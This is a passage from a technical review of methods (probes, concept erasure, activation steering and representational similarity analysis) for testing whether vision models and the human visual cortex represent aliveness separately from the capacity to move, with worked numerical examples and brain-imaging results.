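Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out when this type of generalisation can be fully reliable. If the probe is trained in the standard way and its answers must not depend on which valid set of examples it saw, two conditions have to hold. Each vector must be a sum of separate parts, such as one for aliveness and one for movement capacity. The direction in which the vector shifts when one property changes must also be at right angles to the direction for the other, which lets a threshold learned on living things work on non-living ones.

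Current models meet these conditions only partly. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, Uselis and colleagues found that such sums explained about 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation in the relevant part of the vectors, against 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network. The average cosine between directions for different properties was about 0.1, against 0.32 in the untrained network. Models with a better fit were also more accurate on combinations absent from the probe's training set. Most of the images were artificial, with properties such as shape, size, colour and position that the researchers could combine freely. Being alive and being able to move go together in the photographs that models learn from, so models may well represent them less separately.

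### Erasing aliveness without erasing movement

Concept erasure tests separation by removing aliveness instead. The simplest version replaces a vector *x* with *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*, where *w* is the aliveness direction. If *x* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), then *w*·*x* is 2 and the new vector is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with *w* is zero, so it has no component along the aliveness direction.

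Repeating the step with new probes damages the vectors more and more. Belrose and colleagues found a way to finish in one step, which *LEACE* (2023) describes. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess at a property if and only if the groups have the same average vector. The reason is that a linear probe's average score over a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so equal averages leave it nothing to use. The formula for the erasure is

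r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *W* whitens the data, stretching and rotating the vectors until they vary equally in every direction. *P* picks out the direction that separates the groups, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. Of all the linear edits that make the group averages equal, this one changes the vectors least. According to *MidSteer* (2026), removing a single direction by plain projection gives the same result only when the data are already centred and whitened.

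Neither method is safe when the two properties are correlated in the image set. A model could separate them perfectly, with one number for aliveness and one for movement, each +1 or −1. If the set contains 80 cats, 20 trees, 20 cars and 80 rocks, the movement number averages +0.6 over the living things, which are mostly cats, and −0.6 over the non-living things, which are mostly rocks. Erasing aliveness has to make these averages equal, so it subtracts 0.6 from every living thing's movement number and adds 0.6 to every non-living thing's.

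| Object | Number in set | Movement score before | Movement score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Tree | 20 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Car | 20 | +1 | +1.6 |
| Rock | 80 | −1 | −0.4 |

Erasing aliveness shrinks the gap between cats and rocks from 2 to 0.8, even though the model represents the two properties completely separately. He and colleagues derived a formula for the damage this does when the scores are noisy. Suppose noise in the movement score means that a mover outscores a still thing 90 per cent of the time. After erasure, a cat outscores a rock only 70 per cent of the time, while a car outscores a tree 98 per cent of the time. Cats paired with rocks make up 64 per cent of all pairs of a mover and a still thing, and cars paired with trees only 4 per cent, so overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.77. A researcher unaware of this effect would wrongly conclude that the model's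 representation of movement depended partly on aliveness.

The effect is large in real data. The X-ray study used 19,237 chest images in which chest tubes were strongly associated with collapsed lungs. When He and colleagues erased the tubes from vectors made by RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. About 73 per cent of that drop came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one, which correspond to the cats and rocks. The AUROC of a small non-linear network fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the vectors, in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

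SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, does not solve this problem. It adds a second requirement, that the vectors keep their covariance with a property the researcher wants to protect (*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, 2026). But when a new linear probe was trained after the erasure, SPLINCE and LEACE gave nearly the same results on the X-rays, differing by at most 0.009.

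Balancing the image set solves this problem. With equal numbers of cats, trees, cars and rocks, the average movement score is the same for living and non-living things, so erasing aliveness doesn't need to change it. If balance is impossible, the researcher can erase aliveness with a single edit that removes the difference between living and non-living things both among movers and among still things. He and colleagues call this TC-LEACE, and on the X-rays it brought the linear probe back up to 0.865. In the example with cats and rocks, it would leave every movement score at +1 or −1. The test is still fair because if the model's only clue to movement were aliveness, the edit would reduce the movement probe to chance.

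TC-LEACE needs enough trees and cars to estimate the two differences. The smallest group in the X-ray data had about 100 training images, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, and the erasure worked only approximately on new patients. Any eraser should be fitted on one group of objects and checked on another, because a linear probe for the erased property scores exactly 0.5 by construction on the data used for fitting.

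Erasure also removes only what linear probes can detect. In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, He and colleagues erased attributes from CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, a model that learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. On new images, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 on the erased attribute, while small non-linear networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. If a linear movement probe still works after aliveness is erased, that shows the two properties are linearly separable. A non-linear movement probe needs a non-linear eraser to support the same conclusion.

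### Changing the activations and watching the output

A probe shows that information is present in the vectors, but the rest of the network might not use it. To test this, a researcher can change the vectors in the middle of the computation, let the remaining layers run and compare the outputs.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, make this fairly simple. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes tests that use questions of the form "Is the object this or that? Answer yes or no", where a good edit flips the answer. The researcher could take a photograph of a rock, add a multiple of the movement probe's direction to its vectors, and ask whether the object can move and whether it is alive. If the model uses the two properties separately, the first answer should change from no to yes and the second should stay at no. Subtracting the direction from the vectors for a photograph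 of a cat should change the first answer from yes to no and leave the second at yes. Adding a random direction of the same length is the essential control, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt the answers.

The same idea works with features that nobody labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that changing features for bird markings predictably changed which species a classifier chose. Suppressing features for sand or grass removed those materials from a model's map of a scene and left the rest of the map intact.

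Researchers usually name such features by looking at the pictures that activate them most, but a feature that responds most to cats, dogs and horses could stand for fur, life or movement. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this ambiguity by editing one feature at a time in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They strengthen or weaken the feature in the patches where it is most active, run the rest of the model and use a separate decoder to turn the result back into a picture. The changes in the picture give a clue to what the feature means.

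In a test of whether the edited pictures help, a language model predicted which of two new images would activate a feature more. For features of DINOv3 on a set of bird photographs, it was right 73.0 per cent of the time after seeing examples with high and low activation, and 74.8 per cent after also seeing the edited pictures. On ImageNet's everyday objects, adding the edited pictures slightly lowered its accuracy, from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent. The method is also less suited to the capacity to move than to feather patterns, because being able to move has no single visible mark that a decoded picture could show.

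### What probes of semantic attributes have found

The broadest set of results comes from Oneata and colleagues. They started with a psychology dataset in which volunteers listed the attributes of familiar things, such as "is dangerous" or "has four legs". They merged near-duplicates, dropped rare attributes and kept 278. Volunteers leave out many true attributes (someone may list teeth for a tiger but not for a cat), so the researchers used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether each attribute was a common trait of each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, which took more than 515,000 judgements. This raised the number of objects labelled "is dangerous" from 121 to 299. In a check on ten attributes, GPT-4o agreed with 94 to 100 per cent of the volunteers' original entries.

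For vision models, Oneata and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors over the patches of each photograph and then over all the photographs of an object. They gave text-only models the object's name instead. For each attribute, they trained a separate logistic probe without regularisation and tested it on objects not used in training. They scored each probe by its F1 minus the F1 expected from guessing. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that were right with the share of true cases it found.

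| Model | What it learned from | F1 above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | nothing | 15.4 |
| ViT-MAE | images with parts hidden | 35.6 |
| FastText | text (word vectors) | 40.2 |
| Max ViT | images with category labels | 43.3 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 44.5 |
| Swin-V2 | images with parts hidden | 47.0 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 48.4 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 50.1 |

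Models trained on images and captions did best among the vision models, though Swin-V2 came close without any text. Gemma, a language model given only words for the objects, did as well as the best vision model. This is possible because most of these attributes depend on what kind of thing an object is, so a vision model could reach the same score just by recognising the object.

Motion attributes were among the easiest to predict, along with broad categories and taste. However, Oneata and colleagues warn that many of the motion attributes, among which they include "eats grass", apply only to subsets of animals, so a probe can do well by detecting animals. The more an attribute's objects fell within one broad category, such as animals or food, the better the probes performed, with a correlation of 0.594 for CLIP. They report no score for aliveness, and they did not run a cross-condition test,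 so the good result for motion is open to the problem shown in the 90 per cent example.

Their second dataset contains ratings of 155 of the objects on 65 scales, two of which could help. *SCRIBE* (2026) defines "Motion" as showing "visually observable movement" and "Biomotion" as moving like a living thing. A car should score high on the first and low on the second, so comparing probes for the two scales on vehicles would be a simple way to separate movement from animal movement, although 155 objects are very few for vectors of this length. *Perceptual and Motor Attribute Ratings for 559 Object Concepts* (Amsel, Urbach and Kutas, 2012) is a larger source of labels, with ratings by 376 people of 559 nouns on motion, graspability and five other attributes. Graspability is closer to whether an object can be moved than to whether it can move.

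Later probes have the same gap. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) finds that linear probes predict human ratings of animacy-related attributes with less error than ratings of the other attributes, both in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Living things score high on the animacy-related attributes, so the result could come from a model that detects animals or from one that represents life.

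Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, come closer to comparing life with movement. They trained networks on unlabelled photographs. Each network had "experts" and a gate that sent every image to two of them. Across separately trained copies, the experts split the images mainly into animate and inanimate things. The researchers then described each expert using 66 dimensions that earlier work had derived from people's similarity judgements, including separate dimensions for "animal-related" and "transportation-/movement-related". In the four-expert network, the gate sent animal-related images mainly to two experts, and the expert that received transport images also favoured furniture and electronics. Vehicles were therefore grouped with other manufactured things rather than with animals, which is evidence against a shared category of things that move, at least in these small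 networks.

The same study gives a good reason to test on a second set of images. One expert seemed to respond to deer in the first set, but on the more varied THINGS photographs it turned out to respond more strongly to grainy textures.

*Memory for Attention* (2026) used CLIP to score pictures of 322 simulated household objects against the phrases "a movable household object" and "a fixed built-in fixture". The relative scores correlated at only 0.40 with how movable the objects really were. This test involved no additional training, so a trained probe might do better.

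Probes of video models have tested for properties other than the capacity to move, though these models seem a natural place to look for it. *What, Where, and How* (2026) probes every layer of two video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, for camera movement, intuitive physics and unusual events. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compares three families of video model on physics. Neither probes for whether a thing in a still picture could move. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) addresses agency by testing whether vision-language models expect an actor in a video to pursue a goal, but it examines the models' answers rather than their activations.

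Some evidence suggests that training on video leaves traces of motion in how a model processes still images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes still images generated to increase the predicted response of a motion-sensitive brain area, using features from the video model V-JEPA 2. The images filled with streaks and converging lines, like a photograph of something speeding past. These cues show that a thing is moving, which is different from being able to move. A probe trained on images of running dogs and breaking waves could rely entirely on such cues, so its test images should include sleeping dogs and parked cars.

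## Comparing patterns of similarity when properties overlap

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the whole activation vector, whereas a probe picks out one property and ignores the rest. The researcher measures how far apart a layer places each pair of images, then tests whether aliveness or movement capacity could account for those distances. RSA needs no training, and because it uses distances rather than the activations themselves, it can compare a layer of 768 numbers with 100 voxels or a single column of ratings. Overlapping properties are a problem for RSA too, though a less visible one than for probes.

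### From vectors to distances

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) divides RSA into three steps. The researcher first computes the distance between every pair of images and records the distances in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with one row and one column per image. The researcher then scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts those distances, and finally compares the hypotheses with one another.

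A hypothetical layer produces only two numbers per image. The first is 3 for living things and 0 for everything else. The second is 1 for things that can move and 0 for things that can't. A cat is (3, 1), a tree (3, 0), a car (0, 1) and a house (0, 0), and the squared distance between the cat and the car is (3 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 9.

Each hypothesis gets an RDM as well. In the aliveness RDM, a pair scores 0 if both things are alive or neither is, and 1 if only one is. The movement RDM scores pairs the same way, based on whether each thing can move.

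| Pair | Aliveness RDM | Movement RDM | Squared distance in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and tree | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Cat and house | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Tree and car | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Tree and house | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Car and house | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An RDM for four images has 16 cells but only six distinct pairs, because the diagonal compares each image with itself and the lower half repeats the upper half. Across these pairs, the layer's distances correlate at 0.99 with the aliveness RDM and at −0.41 with the movement RDM. A probe could read movement capacity from the layer's second number without error, even though the negative correlation suggests that the layer doesn't represent it.

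The comparison has two problems. The aliveness and movement RDMs are not independent, even though the properties are, and the layer's value for aliveness is much larger than its value for movement.

### Why crossed properties have correlated RDMs

The labels for aliveness and movement correlate at zero, as in any balanced grid, but their RDMs correlate at −0.5. With one object in each cell of the grid, no two objects match on both properties, so both pairs that score 0 for aliveness score 1 for movement, and vice versa. Including the diagonal, where each object is compared with itself, would bring the correlation back to zero, but those cells are zero for every system and so carry no information.

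More images per cell provide the missing pairs. With *n* images in each of the four cells there are 2*n*(4*n* − 1) pairs. Of these, 4*n*² differ in aliveness, 4*n*² differ in movement capacity and 2*n*² differ in both, and the correlation between the two RDMs works out as

−1 / (2(2*n* − 1))

One image per cell gives −0.5, two give −0.17 and eight give −0.03. With 32 per cell, or 128 images in all, the value is −0.008, which is small enough to ignore. If a researcher averages photographs into one vector per object, these counts refer to objects rather than photographs.

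If the cells are unequal, the RDMs correlate positively. In a large image set where two yes/no properties each hold for half the images, a correlation of *r* between the labels produces a correlation of roughly *r*² between the RDMs. Jozwik and colleagues reported correlations of 0.36 and 0.64 for their selected and random image sets, but these were between ratings, so the corresponding RDMs would correlate at only about 0.13 and 0.41. For two RDMs to correlate at 0.64, the labels would have to correlate at 0.8. The two kinds of correlation are easy to confuse, so a paper should state which one it reports.

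### What each property adds

Unique variance carries over directly to RDMs: for movement, it is the R² of a regression on both RDMs minus the R² of a regression on the aliveness RDM alone. With only two predictors, three correlations are enough to calculate it. If *a* is the correlation of the aliveness RDM with the layer's RDM, *m* that of the movement RDM with the layer's RDM, and *c* the correlation between the two predictors, then

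unique variance of movement = (*m* − *a* × *c*)² / (1 − *c*²)

Suppose *a* is 0.30 and *m* is 0.20. Aliveness alone explains 0.30² = 0.09 of the variance in the layer's distances, and movement alone explains 0.20² = 0.04. The amount movement explains beyond aliveness depends on *c*. If *c* is 0.36, movement adds (0.20 − 0.108)² / (1 − 0.1296) = 0.0097, about 1 per cent of the variance. If *c* is 0.64, it adds (0.20 − 0.192)² / (1 − 0.4096) = 0.0001.

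| Correlation between the two RDMs | Movement adds | Aliveness adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
| 0.36 | 0.0097 | 0.0597 |
| 0.64 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 |

The layer is equally similar to the movement RDM in all three rows, and the product *a* × *c* explains why the result still changes so much. If a layer represented aliveness but not movement, its distances would still correlate with the movement RDM at about 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.19 because of the overlap, and the observed 0.20 is only slightly higher. We therefore can't use these images to distinguish a layer that represents movement weakly from one that doesn't represent it at all. More careful statistics wouldn't help, but different images might.

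Very small image sets cause the opposite error. With the four-object correlation of −0.5 and the same 0.30 and 0.20, movement would add 0.163 to R², about four times what it explains by itself. This is called suppression. Each predictor cancels part of the other's misfit, so together they explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone. A unique variance larger than the property's own R² is a reason to check the correlation between the RDMs.

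### Layers that represent neither property

Even in a balanced grid, an effect attributed to movement can come from something else. In this example, the grid has 128 images, with 32 in each cell, made up of eight photographs from each of four categories. The living things that can move are all animals, and the other cells contain no animals. Four hypothetical layers would give the following results.

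| What the layer separates | Correlation with the movement RDM |
|---|---|
| Things that can move from things that can't | 1.00 |
| Living from non-living things | −0.01 |
| Animals from everything else | 0.25 |
| Sixteen categories, all equally far apart | 0.24 |

A layer that only detects animals would also correlate with the aliveness RDM at 0.25, and movement would appear to add 0.065 beyond aliveness. That is more than six times the value in the first worked case, even though this layer cannot distinguish a car from a house. "Animal" is the combination of living and moving, so a regression that contains only those two properties attributes part of the effect to each. The layer that sorts images into sixteen categories gets its score because two photographs of the same category always match on movement.

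The remedy is to include RDMs for the alternative explanations in both regressions. An RDM for "animal", or for ratings of animal appearance, accounts for similarity due to animal detection, and an RDM for category accounts for similarity due to recognising kinds of object. Leaving out all pairs from the same category removes the effect of recognising kinds of object, but not the effect of animal detection. As with probes, a researcher can also repeat the analysis on non-living things alone.

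Colour and edges need a control of the same kind, such as the RDM that Jozwik and colleagues took from AlexNet's first layer. In a test of another model, that model's own first layer or an untrained copy of the network could also be used. Controls that overlap with movement capacity reduce the variance it can uniquely explain, which makes a positive result more convincing and a null result less convincing.

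### Distances, ranks and weights

The usual distances for a model are Euclidean distance, its square, and correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. Euclidean and correlation distance can disagree. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of zero because their numbers rise in step, but the Euclidean distance between them is 3.7. Correlation distance is useful when a high-contrast photograph simply raises every number in the vector, but it is a poor choice if the layer responds more strongly overall to things that can move. It also can't turn a single rating into an RDM, since one number has no pattern to correlate. Jozwik and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which for a single rating is the size of the difference.

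With squared Euclidean distance, the contributions of separate properties add up. In the imaginary layer, aliveness contributes 9 to the squared distance between the cat and the house, and movement capacity contributes 1, for a total of 10. Unsquared distances don't add up, because the total is 3.2 rather than 3 + 1 = 4. A regression on RDMs assumes that contributions add, so squared distances suit it best. The sum is exact only if the two properties lie at right angles in the layer. With a cosine of 0.1, about the average that Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found between properties in vision models, the squared distance would be 10.6 between the cat and the house and 9.4 between the tree and the car, instead of 10 for both. This error is tolerable.

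Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, tested how much these choices matter. They generated artificial responses from a known set of features and tested whether each method chose that set over a rival set in which they had replaced some of the features, repeating this 1,000 times per condition. When the responses were a weighted sum of the features, ordinary regression chose the right set more often than RSA with correlation distance and rank correlation, but not more often than RSA with correlation distance and linear correlation. When the responses depended on the distances between stimuli through an S-shaped curve, RSA chose the right set more often than regression if it used correlation distance, but not if it used Euclidean distance. Since no setting was best in every condition, it is sensible to fix the settings in advance and report whether the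 conclusion holds under the other common ones.

Two RDMs can be compared with a linear (Pearson) or a rank (Spearman) correlation. Linear correlation assumes that the layer's distances rise in proportion to the predicted ones. Rank correlation assumes only that larger predictions go with larger distances, which is safer when nobody knows how a difference of five points on a rating scale should translate into activations. RDMs are often built with correlation distance and then compared with rank correlation. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses this method to compare models with brains and behaviour. But ranks don't add up as squared distances do, so the regression used to estimate unique variance works better on the distances themselves. Jozwik and colleagues used rank correlations to test each property separately and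 regression to find what each one added.

Rank correlation also favors yes/no labels over graded ratings. Half the pairs in a yes/no RDM tie at 0 and half at 1, and standard software gives tied pairs their average rank. A yes/no RDM that puts every pair in the correct half would score 0.87 against a layer whose distances are all different. A graded RDM that also puts every pair in the correct half, but orders the pairs randomly within each half, would score 0.75, although it contains the same correct information. Schütt and colleagues recommend a version of Spearman's coefficient that equals the average result of breaking ties at random, which gives both RDMs 0.75. The choice of coefficient matters whenever one property has yes/no biological labels and the other has graded ratings.

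The regression weights should not be negative. If the aliveness and movement RDMs correlated at 0.9, and the layer's correlations with them stayed at 0.30 and 0.20, an ordinary regression would give movement a negative weight, and movement would appear to add 0.026 to the variance explained. A negative weight would mean that the layer places two things closer together because one can move and the other can't. Schütt and colleagues point out that stretching or shrinking a model's features only multiplies their squared-distance RDMs by positive numbers, so a negative weight doesn't correspond to anything a layer could do. With weights restricted to zero or above, movement adds nothing in this example. Jozwik and colleagues imposed this restriction, as did Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025), who compared networks with the visual cortex in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements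 yields scene representations*.

In simulations by Gao and colleagues, learning a weight for each feature improved the fit of both the correct feature set and the rival set, but did not consistently make it easier to tell which was correct.

Brain recordings, unlike frozen models, also need a correction for noise. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) explains that noise makes two response patterns look further apart than they are. The size of this error can vary across pairs. To correct for it, researchers estimate each difference twice, from separate repetitions, and multiply the two estimates so that the noise averages out.

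### Chance, and the number of layers

An RDM for 128 images has 8,128 pairs, but they aren't independent observations, because each image appears in 127 of them. A standard significance test assumes independence, so it would treat a correlation of 0.03 as significant.

A permutation test avoids the problem. The researcher shuffles the movement labels among the images, builds a new movement RDM, recalculates the unique variance, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that yield at least as much unique variance as the real labels. As with probes, all photographs of an object should share one label in each shuffle. The researcher should also shuffle living and non-living things separately, so that every shuffle preserves the overlap between aliveness and movement. The test is useless for very small sets because there are too few possible shuffles. Four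 objects, for example, can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value could never fall below one third.

Shuffling can show that a result is better than chance but not how much it would change with other images. To estimate that change, *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of images from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the fit. Schütt and colleagues add that the calculation must leave out any pair made up of an image and its own copy. The distance between the two is zero in every RDM, so including it would make every hypothesis seem to fit better than it does.

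Schütt and colleagues also warn that testing across participants supports conclusions about new people but not about new images. Jozwik and colleagues tested each property across their 19 participants, so their p-values apply only to other people looking at the same 128 pictures. A frozen model has no participants, so the images are the only sample.

Even a highly significant correlation between RDMs is weak support for a hypothesis. Schütt and colleagues note that RDMs tend to correlate positively even when the representations are very different, because pictures that look alike are close together in nearly every system. A movement RDM should therefore outperform the animal RDM and the first-layer RDM, as well as chance.

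Testing two properties in each of 24 layers makes 48 tests, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold two or three can be expected to come out significant by chance if there is no real effect. Jozwik and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they reported as significant. Researchers can instead record the highest unique variance found in any layer in each shuffle, then compare the highest value from the unshuffled data with those records. This suits layers well because neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the method less strict than dividing the threshold by 24.

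Choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same images inflates the score, as it does with probes. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* describes a procedure that avoids this by choosing each model's layer on one set of images and reporting its score on another. Thorat, Doerig and colleagues instead reported each network's score at its best-matching stage. Their own networks had several layers at each of many successive glimpses of a scene, so they had more chances of a high best score than the ordinary networks in the comparison.

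### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Using more images doesn't fix the second problem with the imaginary layer, the larger number for aliveness. In a large balanced set, the aliveness RDM would still correlate with the layer's distances at 0.99 and the movement RDM at only 0.11, because RSA on squared distances squares the imbalance between properties. Movement accounts for a tenth of the variance in the activations (1 part against 9) but only about an eightieth of the variance in the squared distances (1 against 81).

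Real networks can represent features this unequally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to output two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both correctly for every new example. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, review the experiment and report that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the activations just before the output, while the hard one explained about 5 per cent.

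By the same arithmetic as for the imaginary layer, a feature with a tenth of the other's activation variance has about a hundredth of its influence on squared distances. If the rest of the variance is spread thinly over many directions, the hard feature's RDM would explain about 1 per cent of the variance in the layer's RDM, a correlation near 0.10. The correlation would be this low even though the network computes the property without error and the two features don't overlap. An overlap like those in the worked cases would reduce it to almost zero.

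The network did use the hard feature, although it represented that feature weakly. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with the hard feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answers about the hard feature without affecting its answers about the easy one, unless the multiple was extremely large. They also tried keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most. With two directions, the network still answered perfectly about the easy feature, but its answers about the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Compressing activation vectors before RSA, a common way to save time, could therefore remove a property entirely.

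They found several causes for the gap in variance between features. Features that a network learns first take up more variance, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features that are rare in the training data take up less. A network can also compute a hard feature in several different ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

Movement capacity is plausibly the "hard" property for a vision model, because fish, cars and waves share few visible marks, but Lampinen and colleagues' tests on images show that such predictions are risky. They trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks. In ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, shape accounted for the most, even though colour was still the easiest feature for them to learn.

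The same bias can distort comparisons between whole networks. In another test, two networks that computed hard features were less similar to each other under RSA than either was to a network that computed only easy ones. Switching to cosine distance gave similar results. *Representation biases* warns against expecting a new measure to solve this, because a measure that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal.

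*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reaches a related result in simulations that hold two systems' agreement on a task constant while adding variation that they share but that is irrelevant to the task. The RSA score soon levels off as the irrelevant variation dominates. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically, in networks simple enough to analyse exactly, that a network's RSA scores with other networks can rise and fall while the function it computes stays the same, unless something forces the network into one particular geometry.

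A unique variance near zero could mean that the layer doesn't represent movement capacity, that it represents it in a low-variance direction, or that movement capacity and aliveness overlap too much in the image set to be separated. The correlation between the two properties' RDMs helps to assess that overlap. To find out whether RSA would miss a low-variance signal, a researcher can add an artificial movement signal to the layer's vectors and increase its size until RSA detects it. If RSA misses a signal with 5 per cent of the variance, the null result doesn't rule out a real signal that small.

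### When a probe and RSA disagree

Suppose a movement probe trained only on animals and plants can also tell cars and waves from houses and rocks, but movement explains no unique variance in an RSA of the same layer. The probe result should be trusted over the RSA result, because it shows that the layer encodes movement in a form that generalizes to other kinds of object, and RSA can easily miss such information. If shifting the activations along the probe's direction also changes the model's answers about movement, as in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the null result from RSA hardly matters.

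The reverse disagreement, in which RSA detects movement but a linear probe does not, is rarer for a mathematical reason. With squared Euclidean distances and many images, the average distance between movers and still things, minus the average distance within the two groups, equals the squared distance between the groups' average vectors. If the movement RDM correlates positively with the layer's RDM, these average vectors must differ. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe can then beat a constant guess on those images. If the probe still fails on new objects, the RSA result probably comes from something particular to the objects in the set, such as several vehicles photographed against the sky. Here too, the probe's result should take precedence if the probe had enough training objects.

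RSA results should take precedence over probe results when the claim is about how a layer is organised rather than what can be extracted from it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a good probe score can reveal little about that organisation. They fed points from a square into networks and trained linear probes to recover each point's two coordinates. Recovery was nearly perfect even in a network with random weights, once it was about 100 numbers wide. They then did the reverse, predicting the activations from the coordinates. In networks 1,024 numbers wide, the coordinates explained 99 per cent of the variance after training with a penalty on large weights, 78 per cent after training without it and about 20 per cent with random weights. A probe for the coordinates scored almost the same in all three.

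In pretrained vision transformers, Kutluozen and colleagues found more structure than in a random network, but much less than if the tested properties dominated the activations. On three sets of artificial images, how well a probe could read the properties diverged from how much variance the properties explained. A low backward score is ambiguous, because a property that the model encodes faithfully along a curve would also score low. A single property should also not be expected to explain most of a layer's variance, because its share can't exceed that of the direction in which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide the score by that ceiling when they compare models.

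The backward regression is a useful compromise between a probe and RSA. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) applies it to language and speech models under the name "encoding probe". The method predicts the activations from several properties together and measures what each one adds. For movement capacity, the other properties would be aliveness, animal appearance and category. Overlap between properties reduces the measured contribution of each, as it does in RSA, but the regression doesn't square the imbalance between strong and weak properties. In the imaginary layer, it would attribute the full tenth of the variance to movement instead of an eightieth.

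RSA is also better for testing whether two whole systems arrange images alike. Linear regression from one system to the other can rescale directions freely, which hides differences in how strongly each system represents a property. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 vision models and checked whether each measure rated models of the same family as more alike than models of different families. The gap between the two groups of scores was 3.95 standard deviations for RSA and 2.33 for linear regression. However, a measure that separates model families well does not necessarily track how the models behave. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared similarity measures with the models' classifications. Procrustes distance and linear centred kernel alignment, which like RSA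 compare overall geometry, agreed best with the classifications, while linear regression agreed only moderately.

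## What recordings from the human visual cortex show

Two research groups have tested whether the human brain represents movement capacity when people view still pictures, and they got different answers.

### Five properties, nineteen people

Jozwik and colleagues showed their 128 photographs to nineteen people, for half a second at a time. In the fMRI scanner, people watched for a change in the brightness of a small cross, and during the EEG recording they watched for a picture of a paper clip. Neither task required them to think about whether an object was alive or could move. They later arranged the pictures by similarity and rated them last, so they didn't know during the recordings which properties the researchers were studying.

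The table shows which properties had a significant effect. Mobility is the researchers' term for movement capacity.

| Property | fMRI, early visual cortex | fMRI, higher visual areas | EEG, unique variance | Similarity judgements, unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | no | no | no | yes |
| Animal appearance | no | yes, weakly | yes, 237–301 ms | yes |
| Agency | weakly | yes | no | yes |
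| Mobility | yes | yes, weakly | no | yes |
| Unpredictability | yes | yes | no | yes |

The fMRI effects were small, and the mobility effect is less secure in higher areas than in early visual cortex. Jozwik and colleagues found it in higher areas when they analysed the 100 most active voxels in each of the regions they had chosen in advance. They also ran a searchlight analysis, which repeats the test in a small sphere centred on each voxel in turn. In that analysis, mobility reached significance only in early visual cortex, and agency only in higher areas. The higher areas may have been responding to people rather than to agency, because the only pictures with positive agency ratings showed humans.

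The most surprising result is that aliveness had no effect, because neuroscientists have long treated the division between living and non-living things as basic to the visual cortex. Jozwik and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex does not represent whether something is judged to be alive. They expect that aliveness would explain a lot in an ordinary image set, where it correlates with the other properties, and they suspect that even in their own set, agency explained some of what would otherwise have been attributed to aliveness. An earlier study with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity, also found that aliveness explained little.

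This null result is only weak evidence that aliveness is absent. RSA can miss a property that accounts for little of the variance, and each person saw each picture only about eleven times, so the data are noisy. The pictures also included a heart and a person on life support, which are hard to classify as alive or not. The result does rule out a large effect of aliveness in this set of pictures.

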